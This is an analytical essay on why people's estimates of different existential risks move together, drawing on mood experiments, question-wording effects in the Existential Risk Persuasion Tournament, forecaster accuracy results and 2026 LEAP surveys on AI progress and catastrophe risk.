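People can also easily form a mistaken opinion in good faith about how fragile the world is, because much of the evidence supports either view. The world survived several nuclear crises during the Cold War, which could mean that the safeguards worked or that people were lucky. Sceptics and worried people can both find plenty of examples, and if each side mainly trusts its own peers, neither will hear much that counts against its view. We also can't use short-run forecasting records to judge who has the better picture of the world, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation in the XPT between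 short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

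## Can mood or the wording of a question shift all of a person's estimates?

Surveys can show that a person's estimates for different risks are high or low together, but they can't easily show why. Experiments can explain this better because a researcher can change one thing, such as people's mood or the wording of a question, and see which estimates move. If reading a sad story raises someone's estimates for both AI and asteroids, at least part of the general level of their estimates comes from something other than beliefs about the world.

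### Reading about one death

The best-known experiment on mood comes from *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky. They had people read short newspaper reports and then estimate how often various fatal or unwelcome events happen. Reading about a tragic death raised people's estimates for many risks. An account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates of homicide no more than estimates of unrelated dangers such as natural hazards, although Johnson and Tversky had expected the largest increases for risks like the one in the report. A happy story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount.

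A report of a stabbing contains no information about floods, so it gave readers no good reason to think floods were more common. Habits with numbers can't explain the result either, because people who read sad stories should have had much the same habits as people who read happy ones.

Psychologists call this reliance on feelings the affect heuristic. *Risk Perception and Affect* contrasts it with logic and scientific deliberation. In the related halo effect, a general impression of something affects judgments of its separate qualities, so people who dislike a technology also tend to think it useless. The economist Tyler Cowen calls it "mood affiliation" when people first choose an optimistic or pessimistic attitude and then adopt the opinions that match it.

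Later experiments suggest that it matters which unpleasant emotion a person feels. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people made optimistic ones, closer to those of happy people. This was true whether the emotion was habitual or induced by the researchers. Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to the sense of uncertainty and lack of control that comes with fear, and the sense of certainty and control that comes with anger. In 2003, Lerner and other colleagues found the same contrast in an experiment on the risk of terrorism with a national sample of 973 Americans.

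*Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (2000), by David DeSteno and colleagues, qualifies Johnson and Tversky's result in a different way. It reports that the effect depended on how well the emotion matched the event. Sadness mainly raised estimates of how likely saddening events were, and anger mainly raised estimates for events that would make people angry.

A bad mood doesn't always raise every estimate. Someone who is frightened by AI might also give higher figures for other disasters, while someone who is angry with AI companies might not. But most global catastrophes are both sad and frightening, so sadness or fear could affect estimates for many of them at once.

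### How much could mood explain?

Even a strong effect of mood would explain little of the disagreement in the XPT. Suppose half the forecasters were in a mood that doubled all their odds, and mood was the only thing linking a person's estimates of different risks. If people's log-odds for each risk had a standard deviation of 2.30 (a factor of ten in the odds), the correlation between any two risks would be only about 0.02. To produce a correlation of 0.6, the mood would have to multiply the odds by about 35.

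Feelings could still matter, because forecasters may differ much more in lasting temperament than in the moods an experimenter can induce with a newspaper story. Researchers can't randomly assign people an anxious personality, so the evidence on temperament is mostly correlational.

### What anxious people overestimate

Hengen and Alpers (2019), in *What's the Risk?*, surveyed 630 people online, recruited mainly through psychology departments in German-speaking countries. They asked how likely people were to encounter spiders, snakes and everyday causes of worry, and how likely these encounters were to turn out badly, for example with a bite or a panic attack. People rated each likelihood from 1 to 7. The table shows how strongly the ratings correlated with three kinds of fearfulness.

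| Rated likelihood | Fear of spiders | Fear of snakes | Tendency to worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encountering spiders | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Encountering snakes | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Encountering everyday causes of worry | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Panicking at a spider | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Panicking at a snake | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Physical harm from a spider or snake | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
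| Everyday troubles turning out very badly | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

People who were afraid of spiders gave higher estimates for every kind of bad outcome, including those unrelated to spiders, although they did not expect to meet more spiders than other people did. The effect was much stronger for bad outcomes involving spiders. Fear of spiders accounted for about 71% of the variance in how likely people thought they were to panic at a spider, but only about 5% of the variance for panicking at a snake.

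Hengen and Alpers describe fearful people as overestimating these outcomes, but they had no record of what would have happened. Someone with a spider phobia who expects to panic at a spider, for example, is probably right. The weaker correlations with other dangers are more relevant to the general pessimism factor, and a habit of choosing high ratings could have contributed to them.

Some earlier studies found no general effect. People with claustrophobia overestimated only the dangers connected with their fear, and another study found the same pattern in people afraid of flying, heights or public speaking. In a fairly small questionnaire study, patients with anxiety disorders judged risks no differently from other people. Both groups overestimated rare risks and underestimated common ones.

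A specific fear of this kind would make a person resemble Cal, the invented forecaster who gives a high figure only for AI. To make someone resemble Ana, who gives high figures for every risk, anxiety would have to affect risks the person doesn't particularly dread. Trait anxiety, a person's usual level of anxiety, correlated at 0.29 with the rated chance of meeting everyday causes of worry. If temperament correlated at 0.29 with people's estimates for both AI and nuclear war, and nothing else linked the two, those estimates would correlate at only 0.08. For the estimates to correlate at 0.6, temperament would have to correlate at about 0.77 with each. Questionnaires measure temperament imperfectly, so its true influence may be larger than they show, but it would have to be much larger to produce a correlation of 0.6.

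Hengen and Alpers' distinction between meeting a danger and suffering from it also applies to natural catastrophes. People who worry about AI might agree with everyone else about how often supereruptions happen but expect more deaths from one. This could be because they believe societies are fragile, or because they are fearful. In Hengen and Alpers' survey, fearful people gave about the same chance of encountering a danger as others did, but a higher chance of a bad outcome. Asking about eruptions and death tolls separately may therefore not distinguish a belief in fragility from an anxious temperament.

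### A question that lowered the public's answers

Wording had a far larger effect than any of the moods or fears described so far. The Forecasting Research Institute put some of the XPT's questions to a public sample of 912 college graduates. Their median estimates for 2100 were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the forecasters that it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

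The institute then asked the same sample a different version of the question. This version began with about ten events and their probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. People filled in the number X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Fall in log-odds |
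|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 13.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 13.3 |

The odds fell by a factor of more than 600,000 both for AI and for all causes together. In log-odds, the fall for AI is over six times the gap between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters on the same question. The two medians fell by almost the same amount, so people's view of how AI compares with all causes together hardly changed. Karger said the result was a reason to pause before relying on the XPT's figures of 0.38% and 3%.

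The institute changed the answer format and added examples of very rare events at the same time, so it isn't clear which change had this effect. People asked for a percentage may think they should give a whole number between 1 and 99, while seeing a list of very rare events may lead them to think their answer should fall somewhere among those on the list. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to four groups, so that each format appeared both with and without the examples.

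In follow-up work, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger said that these respondents might be very poorly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, the list largely determined their numbers. Without any change of opinion, someone who always picks the rarest example would say 1 in 10 million if the list ended with a newborn becoming president and 1 in 300,000, about 33 times as high, if it ended with lightning.

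The lower answers weren't necessarily better either. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes is about 650 times lower than the XPT superforecasters' median for natural causes alone. Most of the public had probably never tried to estimate the risk, and neither version of the question gave them a way to do it.

### Personal habits with small numbers

Everyone in a survey normally sees the same wording. If that wording pushes all answers up or down by the same amount, it changes the average estimate for each risk but doesn't make Ana's estimates higher than Ben's. Wording can produce a person effect only if people who hold the same opinion respond to the same question with different numbers.

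An example from Karger suggests that people can put different numbers on the same belief. On a *New York Times* podcast, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger recalled it, Khan said she had to be an optimist and then gave about 15%. That is five times the median of the XPT's AI experts, a group often described as worried. Khan may have meant something like "unlikely, but worth taking seriously", which another person would express as 1%.

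Someone with this habit will probably give high figures for other unlikely disasters too. In the table below, two invented people, Dee and Eli, agree completely when they describe four risks in words.

| Risk | Shared opinion | Dee | Eli | Dee minus Eli (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | "A real worry" | 20% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Nuclear war | "Unlikely" | 5% | 1% | 1.65 |
| Engineered pandemic | "Very unlikely" | 1% | 0.05% | 3.01 |
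| Natural catastrophe | "Almost impossible" | 0.5% | 0.001% | 6.22 |

An analyst who saw only the numbers would conclude that Dee was much more pessimistic than Eli. Their estimates are furthest apart on the smallest risk because Dee, unlike Eli, is reluctant to go much below 1%. If habits like these cause much of the general pessimism factor, people should disagree more, in log-odds, as the probabilities get smaller.

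The XPT's data partly fit this prediction. Most of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 lie between about one in a thousand and near certainty. Their estimates for 2030 are much lower and span about ten orders of magnitude. The wider spread for 2030 could also reflect real disagreement about timing, since someone who expects dangerous AI by 2029 and someone who expects it in 2060 will differ far more about 2030 than about 2100. The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war also varied more for 2030 than for 2100, though by less than for AI. Timing seems a less natural explanation there, because nuclear weapons already exist.

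Such habits may explain some of the differences between individuals, but not the gap between experts and superforecasters. The two groups' median estimates were almost identical for extinction from natural causes, where the numbers are smallest.

Researchers can measure such habits by asking about rare events whose frequency they know. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's research priorities in 2023 was finding better ways to ask for low probabilities, and by September 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on this. Karger's examples were the chances of dying from lightning, a bee sting or a falling fridge. The researchers ask for each probability in different ways and see which answers come closest to the real figures. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some methods were producing more accurate answers than others. Karger did not yet know whether this would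 hold up, or whether people do better when they think hard about a small probability or answer without much thought.

Answers to these questions could also help explain the general pessimism factor. If the people who most overestimated deaths from bee stings also gave the highest estimates for AI, nuclear war and asteroids, a habit of giving high numbers would be a likely reason. An anxious person might overestimate deaths from bee stings too, so it would help to also ask about some rare events that nobody fears, such as a newborn becoming president.

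### Pessimism or a readiness to expect extremes

Someone who gives high probabilities to disasters might also give high probabilities to very good outcomes. In that case, "pessimism" would describe only part of their outlook, and the factor might reflect how readily people believe that the future could differ greatly from the present.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for AI Impacts in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents to one question divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.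 Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

Many researchers therefore take both extremes seriously, so they can't be divided simply into optimists and pessimists. But these percentages don't show whether people who gave unusually high figures for extinction also gave unusually high figures for flourishing. The format makes that hard to tell, because people can raise their figure for one outcome only by lowering their figures for others. If people spread their percentage points over the five outcomes with no preference for any of them, the correlation between any two would be −0.25, so even a correlation of zero between the two extremes would be a sign that they tend to go together.

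A fairer test would calculate how much of the probability a person gives to good outcomes goes to extremely good ones, and compare that with the same share for bad outcomes. For example, one researcher might give 30% to extremely good, 10% to good, 10% to neutral, 10% to bad and 40% to extremely bad. The shares would be 75% for good outcomes and 80% for bad ones. Another might give 5%, 40%, 15%, 35% and 5%, making the shares 11% and 12.5%. If most respondents resembled one of these two, they would differ more in how strongly they expect extremes than in how pessimistic they are.

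The XPT's question about economic growth provides some evidence from a topic other than disasters. The AI experts gave a 25% chance of a year with growth above 15%, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%. That gap is about 2.4 to 2.8 in log-odds, which is larger than the gaps for an AI catastrophe (1.90) and extinction from AI (2.09). We wouldn't expect this if the AI experts were simply gloomier about the future.

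These are group medians, and both outcomes depend on how powerful AI becomes, so one belief about AI could explain the whole comparison. Growth of 15% also might not be good for most people if a few companies received nearly all the income. Questions about very good outcomes that have little to do with AI, such as a century without war between major powers, would be more informative. The nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues came close to this, since its experts gave higher probabilities than its superforecasters both to catastrophe and to two new safety measures.

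Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts only over the long run. So if some people do favour extreme outcomes, they do so selectively. This pattern fits a belief that the world could change beyond recognition within a century, but not in the next two years.

The table below shows how answers to three kinds of question could help distinguish the explanations. Each entry compares a person who has high catastrophe estimates with other people.

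| Reason for the high estimates | Very good but unlikely changes | Rare, feared events of known frequency | Rare, harmless events of known frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy or anxious temperament | Lower | Higher | About the same |
| Belief that the world could change greatly | Higher | About the same | About the same |
| Reluctance to write small numbers | Higher | Higher | Higher |

High estimates for very good outcomes would count against gloom as the explanation, but would not show which of the other two explanations was right. Estimates for harmless rare events help decide between those two. A person who accurately estimates the chance that a newborn becomes president can clearly write a very small number when the evidence supports one.

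Personality could also affect how ready someone is to expect great changes. Scientists who agree to spend months in an online forecasting tournament may be unusually open to strange ideas, while superforecasters enter tournaments regularly and don't need such openness to join another. People who are open to strange ideas might find arguments for both extinction and explosive growth more persuasive. The organisers could test this by giving participants a standard personality questionnaire and checking whether openness predicts their estimates better than anxiety does.

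### Do these results apply to practised forecasters?

Johnson and Tversky's participants gave their estimates shortly after reading a newspaper report, whereas the XPT's participants worked on theirs for four months and changed them little. The mood experiments therefore show little that applies to the XPT, except that feelings can affect judgments of unrelated risks.

The public survey is harder to dismiss. Most experts had opinions about these risks before the tournament, and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities, so the wording should affect both groups less than people who had never considered the question. Some direct evidence also suggests that good forecasters use small numbers carefully. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in forecasts of mass atrocities, reports on a study of forecasters' precision co-written by Jeffrey Friedman,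 a political scientist at Dartmouth. Friedman noted that forecasters could distinguish between probabilities in almost any context, and that precision helped them most when the probabilities were very small.

But Friedman's example of a difference that matters was between 5% and 2%. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes was about 0.004%, which is 500 times smaller than 2%. No one can build a record of accuracy at that level from ordinary forecasting questions, because a forecaster would need tens of thousands of them to expect even one such event to happen. Skill at estimating probabilities of a few percent may carry over to much smaller ones, but short-run tournaments can't easily show that it does.

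People who are practised with probabilities also make mistakes, as the impossible answers in the nuclear survey showed. The XPT gave its participants earlier experts' estimates as background reading, which could have influenced their answers in the same way as the list of rare events shown to the public.

As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet given experts or superforecasters the "1 in X" question with examples, though Karger said it might. If the new question lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 100, a much smaller shift than the public's, their median for extinction from AI would fall from 3% to 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' median in the tournament.

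The effect would probably vary across one person's answers. An AI researcher who has thought about AI risk for ten years may give much the same figure however the question is worded, but may never have considered supervolcanoes before the tournament. Wording and personal habits with small numbers would then affect that researcher's estimate for natural catastrophe more than their estimate for AI. Anyone who measures experts' general pessimism by their answers about other disasters is therefore relying on the answers the experts have thought about least.

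## Are the high estimators or the low estimators in error?

The correlations between people's estimates don't show whether the high or the low estimators are in error. If every XPT participant had multiplied all their odds by ten, every estimate would have been 2.30 higher in log-odds. Each person's distance from the average would have stayed the same, and so would every correlation. The general pessimism factor is therefore compatible with the lowest estimates being right, the highest being right, or none being right.

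Ana's odds for most disasters are about ten times Ben's, so at least one of them must be off by a factor of three or more, wherever the best-supported figure lies. To find out which, we need evidence about something other than the estimates.

### Predicting what other people will say

The XPT's participants gave their own long-run estimates and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would estimate. A participant's intersubjective accuracy is how close those predictions came to the groups' actual estimates.

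Clancy points out that the participants who did best on this test gave much lower estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Most accurate fifth | Least accurate fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The gap between the two groups was also smaller among people who predicted others well. It was 1.83 in log-odds in the least accurate fifth and 1.02 in the most accurate. Clancy infers that the people who best understood everyone's arguments ended up with low estimates. Each fifth contains at most 18 people, so the individual figures are rough, but the differences are large.

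*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains the reasoning behind a version called Reciprocal Scoring, which uses predictions of opinions to help predict events. Researchers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median answer. The teams can't agree on an answer in advance, and neither knows what the other believed at the start. If each team expects the other to study the question carefully, its best way to match the other's answer is to study the question carefully too and report what it finds.

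Some experimental evidence supports this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a study that divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-run questions. The first group said what they thought. The second earned money for being close to the truth, and the third for being close to what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the unpaid one.

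However, that study shows only that people forecast better when someone pays them to predict superforecasters. Clancy's argument depends on people who are good at predicting others also having more accurate views of their own about 2100. Karger and his co-authors say that the two kinds of accuracy are closely correlated in the short run, but that no one knows how quickly the correlation weakens over longer periods.

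The main objection is that the method rewards knowing the consensus, whether or not it is right. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who described a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Someone who had studied astrologers closely could predict their horoscopes without learning anything about the future. Karger and colleagues accept that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

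People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone far from the consensus looks inaccurate when guessing others' estimates. Suppose a group's median estimate is 1%, and two people each guess a median halfway, in log-odds, between their own estimate and the true one. The person who believes 10% will guess 3.2%, and the person who believes 0.1% will guess 0.32%. They are about equally wrong in log-odds. But the first is off by 2.2 percentage points and the second by only 0.7, so a score based on percentage points would make the low estimator look more than three times as accurate.

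Something like this happened in the XPT. In the journal version of the study, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This may explain part of the pattern in Clancy's figures, but the result still counts somewhat against the high estimators. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 30% can get a perfect score by recognising that superforecasters will say 1%. The low estimators also had to predict a number far from their own view, the experts' median of 6%. The high estimators seem to have been less aware of how unusual their opinions were, even after months of discussion.

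### How people become experts or superforecasters

Clancy also argues that experts and superforecasters are selected differently. Someone who is too pessimistic about catastrophes in general is more likely to want to study them and so become an expert. He sees no similar reason for people who are too optimistic about catastrophes to enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters who are too optimistic about everything will also find out when their forecasts fail, while experts may work for years without that feedback.

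The first part of the argument is plausible, but studying a danger can also make someone more worried about it for good reasons. Researchers could separate the effect of who enters a field from the effect of studying it by asking students about many risks before they choose a field and again several years later. If future AI safety researchers already gave higher estimates than their classmates for asteroids and nuclear war, Clancy would be right about who enters the field. The XPT offers little support for this claim, since experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median for extinction from natural causes.

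The argument about feedback is weaker for rare events than for common ones. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster always says 0.1% for events that each have a 1% chance of happening, the error adds an average of 0.000081 to their score on each question. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds an average of 0.01, about 123 times as much.

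Some scoring rules penalize the first mistake more heavily, but only when one of the events happens. If each event has a 1% chance, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 will happen, and a forecaster who said 0.1% each time will then have a slightly better record than one who said 1%. Tournaments can therefore correct general optimism about elections or prices while leaving people too optimistic about disasters. They might even encourage that optimism, because forecasters who habitually expect nothing dramatic will usually score well.

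### One bioweapon attack in ten years

There is one small record of experts' forecasts about something close to a catastrophic risk. For a 2014 report, Gary Ackerman and colleagues asked futurists and biosecurity experts how likely various groups were to carry out attacks with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up the probabilities, which implied 1.23 attacks at the low ends of the experts' ranges, 2.75 at the midpoints and 5.4 at the high ends. The actual number of attacks was apparently one.

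He concludes that the low estimates fit better, and they do, but not by much. If attacks occur independently, the chance of exactly one is 36% under the low estimates (1.23 expected attacks), 18% under the midpoints (2.75) and 2% under the high ends (5.4). The result therefore favours the low estimates over the midpoints by only about two to one, although it counts strongly against the high ends. With one more attack, the midpoints would have fitted slightly better than the low estimates.

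The record also compares experts only with one another. Clancy connects it to the XPT by noting that the XPT's median superforecaster gave about the same estimates as experts at the 15th to 20th percentile. So evidence that favors the experts with low estimates also indirectly favors the superforecasters. But an expert who overestimates the number of attacks may still be right about how many people a very successful attack would kill.

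Clancy's other evidence is a 2023 study by Rhys, in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programmes two to nine years after they began. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the true result. This suggests that superforecasters may judge their own uncertainty better, at least for programmes with many precedents.

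Overall, Clancy gives about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts, especially about extinction. He calculates that in a future period when engineered pathogens are a serious threat, the experts' forecasts imply a 0.02286% chance of extinction each year and the superforecasters' a 0.00016% chance. Weighting these by 1 in 4 and 3 in 4 gives about 0.0058%, 36 times the superforecasters' figure. So someone who thinks the low estimators are probably right can still reasonably expect a much higher risk than those estimators do.

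### The people who declined to take part

The XPT's participants may not have been typical experts or superforecasters. Some of the most worried experts probably stayed away, as did at least three superforecasters who dismissed the risks. If many people did the same, each group's median is biased towards the other's, and experts and superforecasters in general disagree more than the participants did.

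The three superforecasters known to have declined would have made little difference, because adding three zeros to the 89 superforecasters' answers would have moved the median by less than two places in the ranking. No one knows how many worried experts did not take part. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he was not very concerned about them, because the XPT's expert estimates were similar to those in earlier studies. Those studies presumably asked for much less than four months of people's time, so a busy expert would have had less reason to refuse.

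We can use details of recruitment to judge how representative the medians are, but not which is nearer the truth. Karger warned against assuming that the answer lies somewhere between them. Researchers have very little evidence on whether people can tell a risk of 1% from one in a million or one in a billion. If they can't, both groups may have given figures that are far too high. This is a real possibility, because the public's answers changed hugely when the institute reworded the question. Both groups could also be too low if the world is changing in ways neither expected. Karger thought that rapid change was also the best reason to trust the experts, since superforecasters had earned their reputation in more ordinary times.

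### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) compares participants' forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as the experts were in their own fields. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

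The correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were also all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The educated members of the public whom the institute surveyed were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, yet their median estimate for extinction fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters.

With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Luck also affects scores on a few dozen questions, which would hide part of any real relationship. If only 40% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.19.

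These results weaken the argument from intersubjective accuracy, which Clancy made more than a year before the results came out. If people who predict others well are better forecasters, and better forecasters give lower estimates of risk, then the people who were most accurate about real events should also have given lower estimates, but they didn't. The two findings don't quite contradict each other, though. If intersubjective accuracy correlated at 0.4 with both short-run accuracy and low estimates of risk, and nothing else linked those two, they would correlate with each other at only 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

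The results also bear on Clancy's point about feedback. Individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A person who learned to forecast from questions like these would learn to expect continuity, which is right in most years but would leave them unprepared for the rare year when it is wrong.

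### Fast progress and dangerous progress

Artificial intelligence was the main exception to the rule that little would change. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
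| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four tests, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the experts' combined probability for all four would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as a single surprise. That makes them modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

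It could also be evidence that they expected technology in general to move quickly, which would help their accuracy on AI because AI did progress rapidly. On green technology, the same expectation made them less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, more than twice the experts' median forecast and well above the superforecasters'. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

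A forecaster who was right about AI progress could still be wrong about catastrophe, which also depends on what people do with powerful systems and how those systems behave. Suppose one forecaster thinks fast progress is 80% likely, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. A second thinks fast progress is only 20% likely, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% if progress is fast and 0.5% if it is slow. Their overall estimates are 12.4% and 0.8%. When both learn that progress is fast, they should move to 15% and 2%. The first was right about progress and the second was wrong, but about three-quarters of the gap between their estimates, in log-odds, remains because they have not yet learned whether 15% or 2% was the better figure.

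The XPT's participants disagreed in much this way. They were only 14 years apart on when advanced AI would arrive but far apart on how dangerous it would be. Because they disagreed mostly about the danger, benchmark scores can settle only a small part of the disagreement.

### How little a quiet year tells us

A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the low estimators. For example, one forecaster might put the chance of a catastrophe between the start of 2023 and the end of 2100 at 10% and another at 1%, with each assuming that the risk is the same every year. A reader starts out thinking the two are equally likely to be right. The table shows how confident the reader should be in the 1% forecaster if no catastrophe happens.

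| No catastrophe by the end of | Chance that 1% was the better forecast |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 50.1% |
| 2050 | 50.8% |
| 2100 | 52.4% |

Even reaching 2100 safely would barely favour the lower estimate, because both forecasters thought this would probably happen. A catastrophe, however, would raise the reader's confidence in the higher estimate from 50% to 91%. If the 10% forecaster expects most of the danger to come after 2050, the years without a catastrophe before then are even weaker evidence for the lower estimate than the table suggests.

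Smaller disasters happen more often, so they could provide evidence sooner if the two sides disagreed about them. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Because these estimates are close, such an event would do little to show which group is right about much larger disasters.

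### Where the forecasters stood in 2026

That survey is part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panel members have also tended to underestimate AI. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. There were only 15 problems in this hardest set, so a few lucky answers could change the score considerably.

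Forecasts about longer software tasks provided a clearer case. In spring 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicted the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from the 1.5 hours that AI had reached when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress that the panel expected by December had already happened.

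Superforecasters have changed their minds about AI more than experts have. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, using a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups.

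On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. They expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the experts said 2030. Both software forecasts may be too late. By the end of 2026, the best AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although the forecasts set a stricter standard.

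The superforecasters changed their minds about the size of AI's effects, which could be good or bad. In the same survey, about 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. We can't assume that they also raised their estimates of catastrophic risk.

The 2026 figures for catastrophe come from experts and depend on how quickly AI develops. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as in the XPT, was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. To combine these into one figure, we would need to know how likely the experts think each kind of progress is. LEAP had instead asked what share of the panel would eventually say that progress had been slow or rapid, and the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute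 first called this a probability in *Introducing LEAP* but corrected the wording after readers objected. Someone nearly certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and someone making a rough guess would both answer 23%, so the answer doesn't show how likely either of them thinks rapid progress is.

Even so, the overall figure should lie between 2% and 10%. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% in 2022, so LEAP's experts are less worried, despite four years in which AI improved faster than almost anyone had forecast. But LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, while the XPT drew heavily on the effective altruism movement. The comparison therefore can't show whether individual experts have become less worried, but it gives some support to Clancy's suspicion that the XPT attracted unusually pessimistic experts. It gives less support to his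 preference for the superforecasters' estimates, because the XPT's superforecasters put the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and LEAP's experts consider it that high even if AI progress is slow.

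## How should a reader adjust an expert's AI figure?

Of the three invented forecasters, Ana and Cal both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and Ben puts it at 2%. Only Ana also gives much higher estimates than Ben for the other three risks. Anyone using these AI figures has to decide how much to lower Ana's to correct for her general pessimism.

### Taking out the person effect

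On the three risks other than AI, Ana's answers average 2.37 higher than Ben's in log-odds. Subtracting that full difference from her AI estimate lowers it from 20% to about 2.3%, and subtracting half lowers it to about 7%. Cal's answers on those risks average the same as Ben's in log-odds, so his AI estimate stays at 20%.

This calculation assumes that Ben's general level is right, and the answers can't establish that. A reader who thinks Ana's level is right should leave her figure alone and add 2.37 to the log-odds of Ben's, which raises his 2% to about 18%. Cal shares Ben's level on the other risks, so this reader should raise Cal's figure too. The table shows the three AI figures after a full adjustment to each of three reference levels.

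| Reference level | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's | 2.3% | 2% | 20% |
| Halfway between Ben's and Ana's | 7% | 6% | 45% |
| Ana's | 20% | 18% | 73% |

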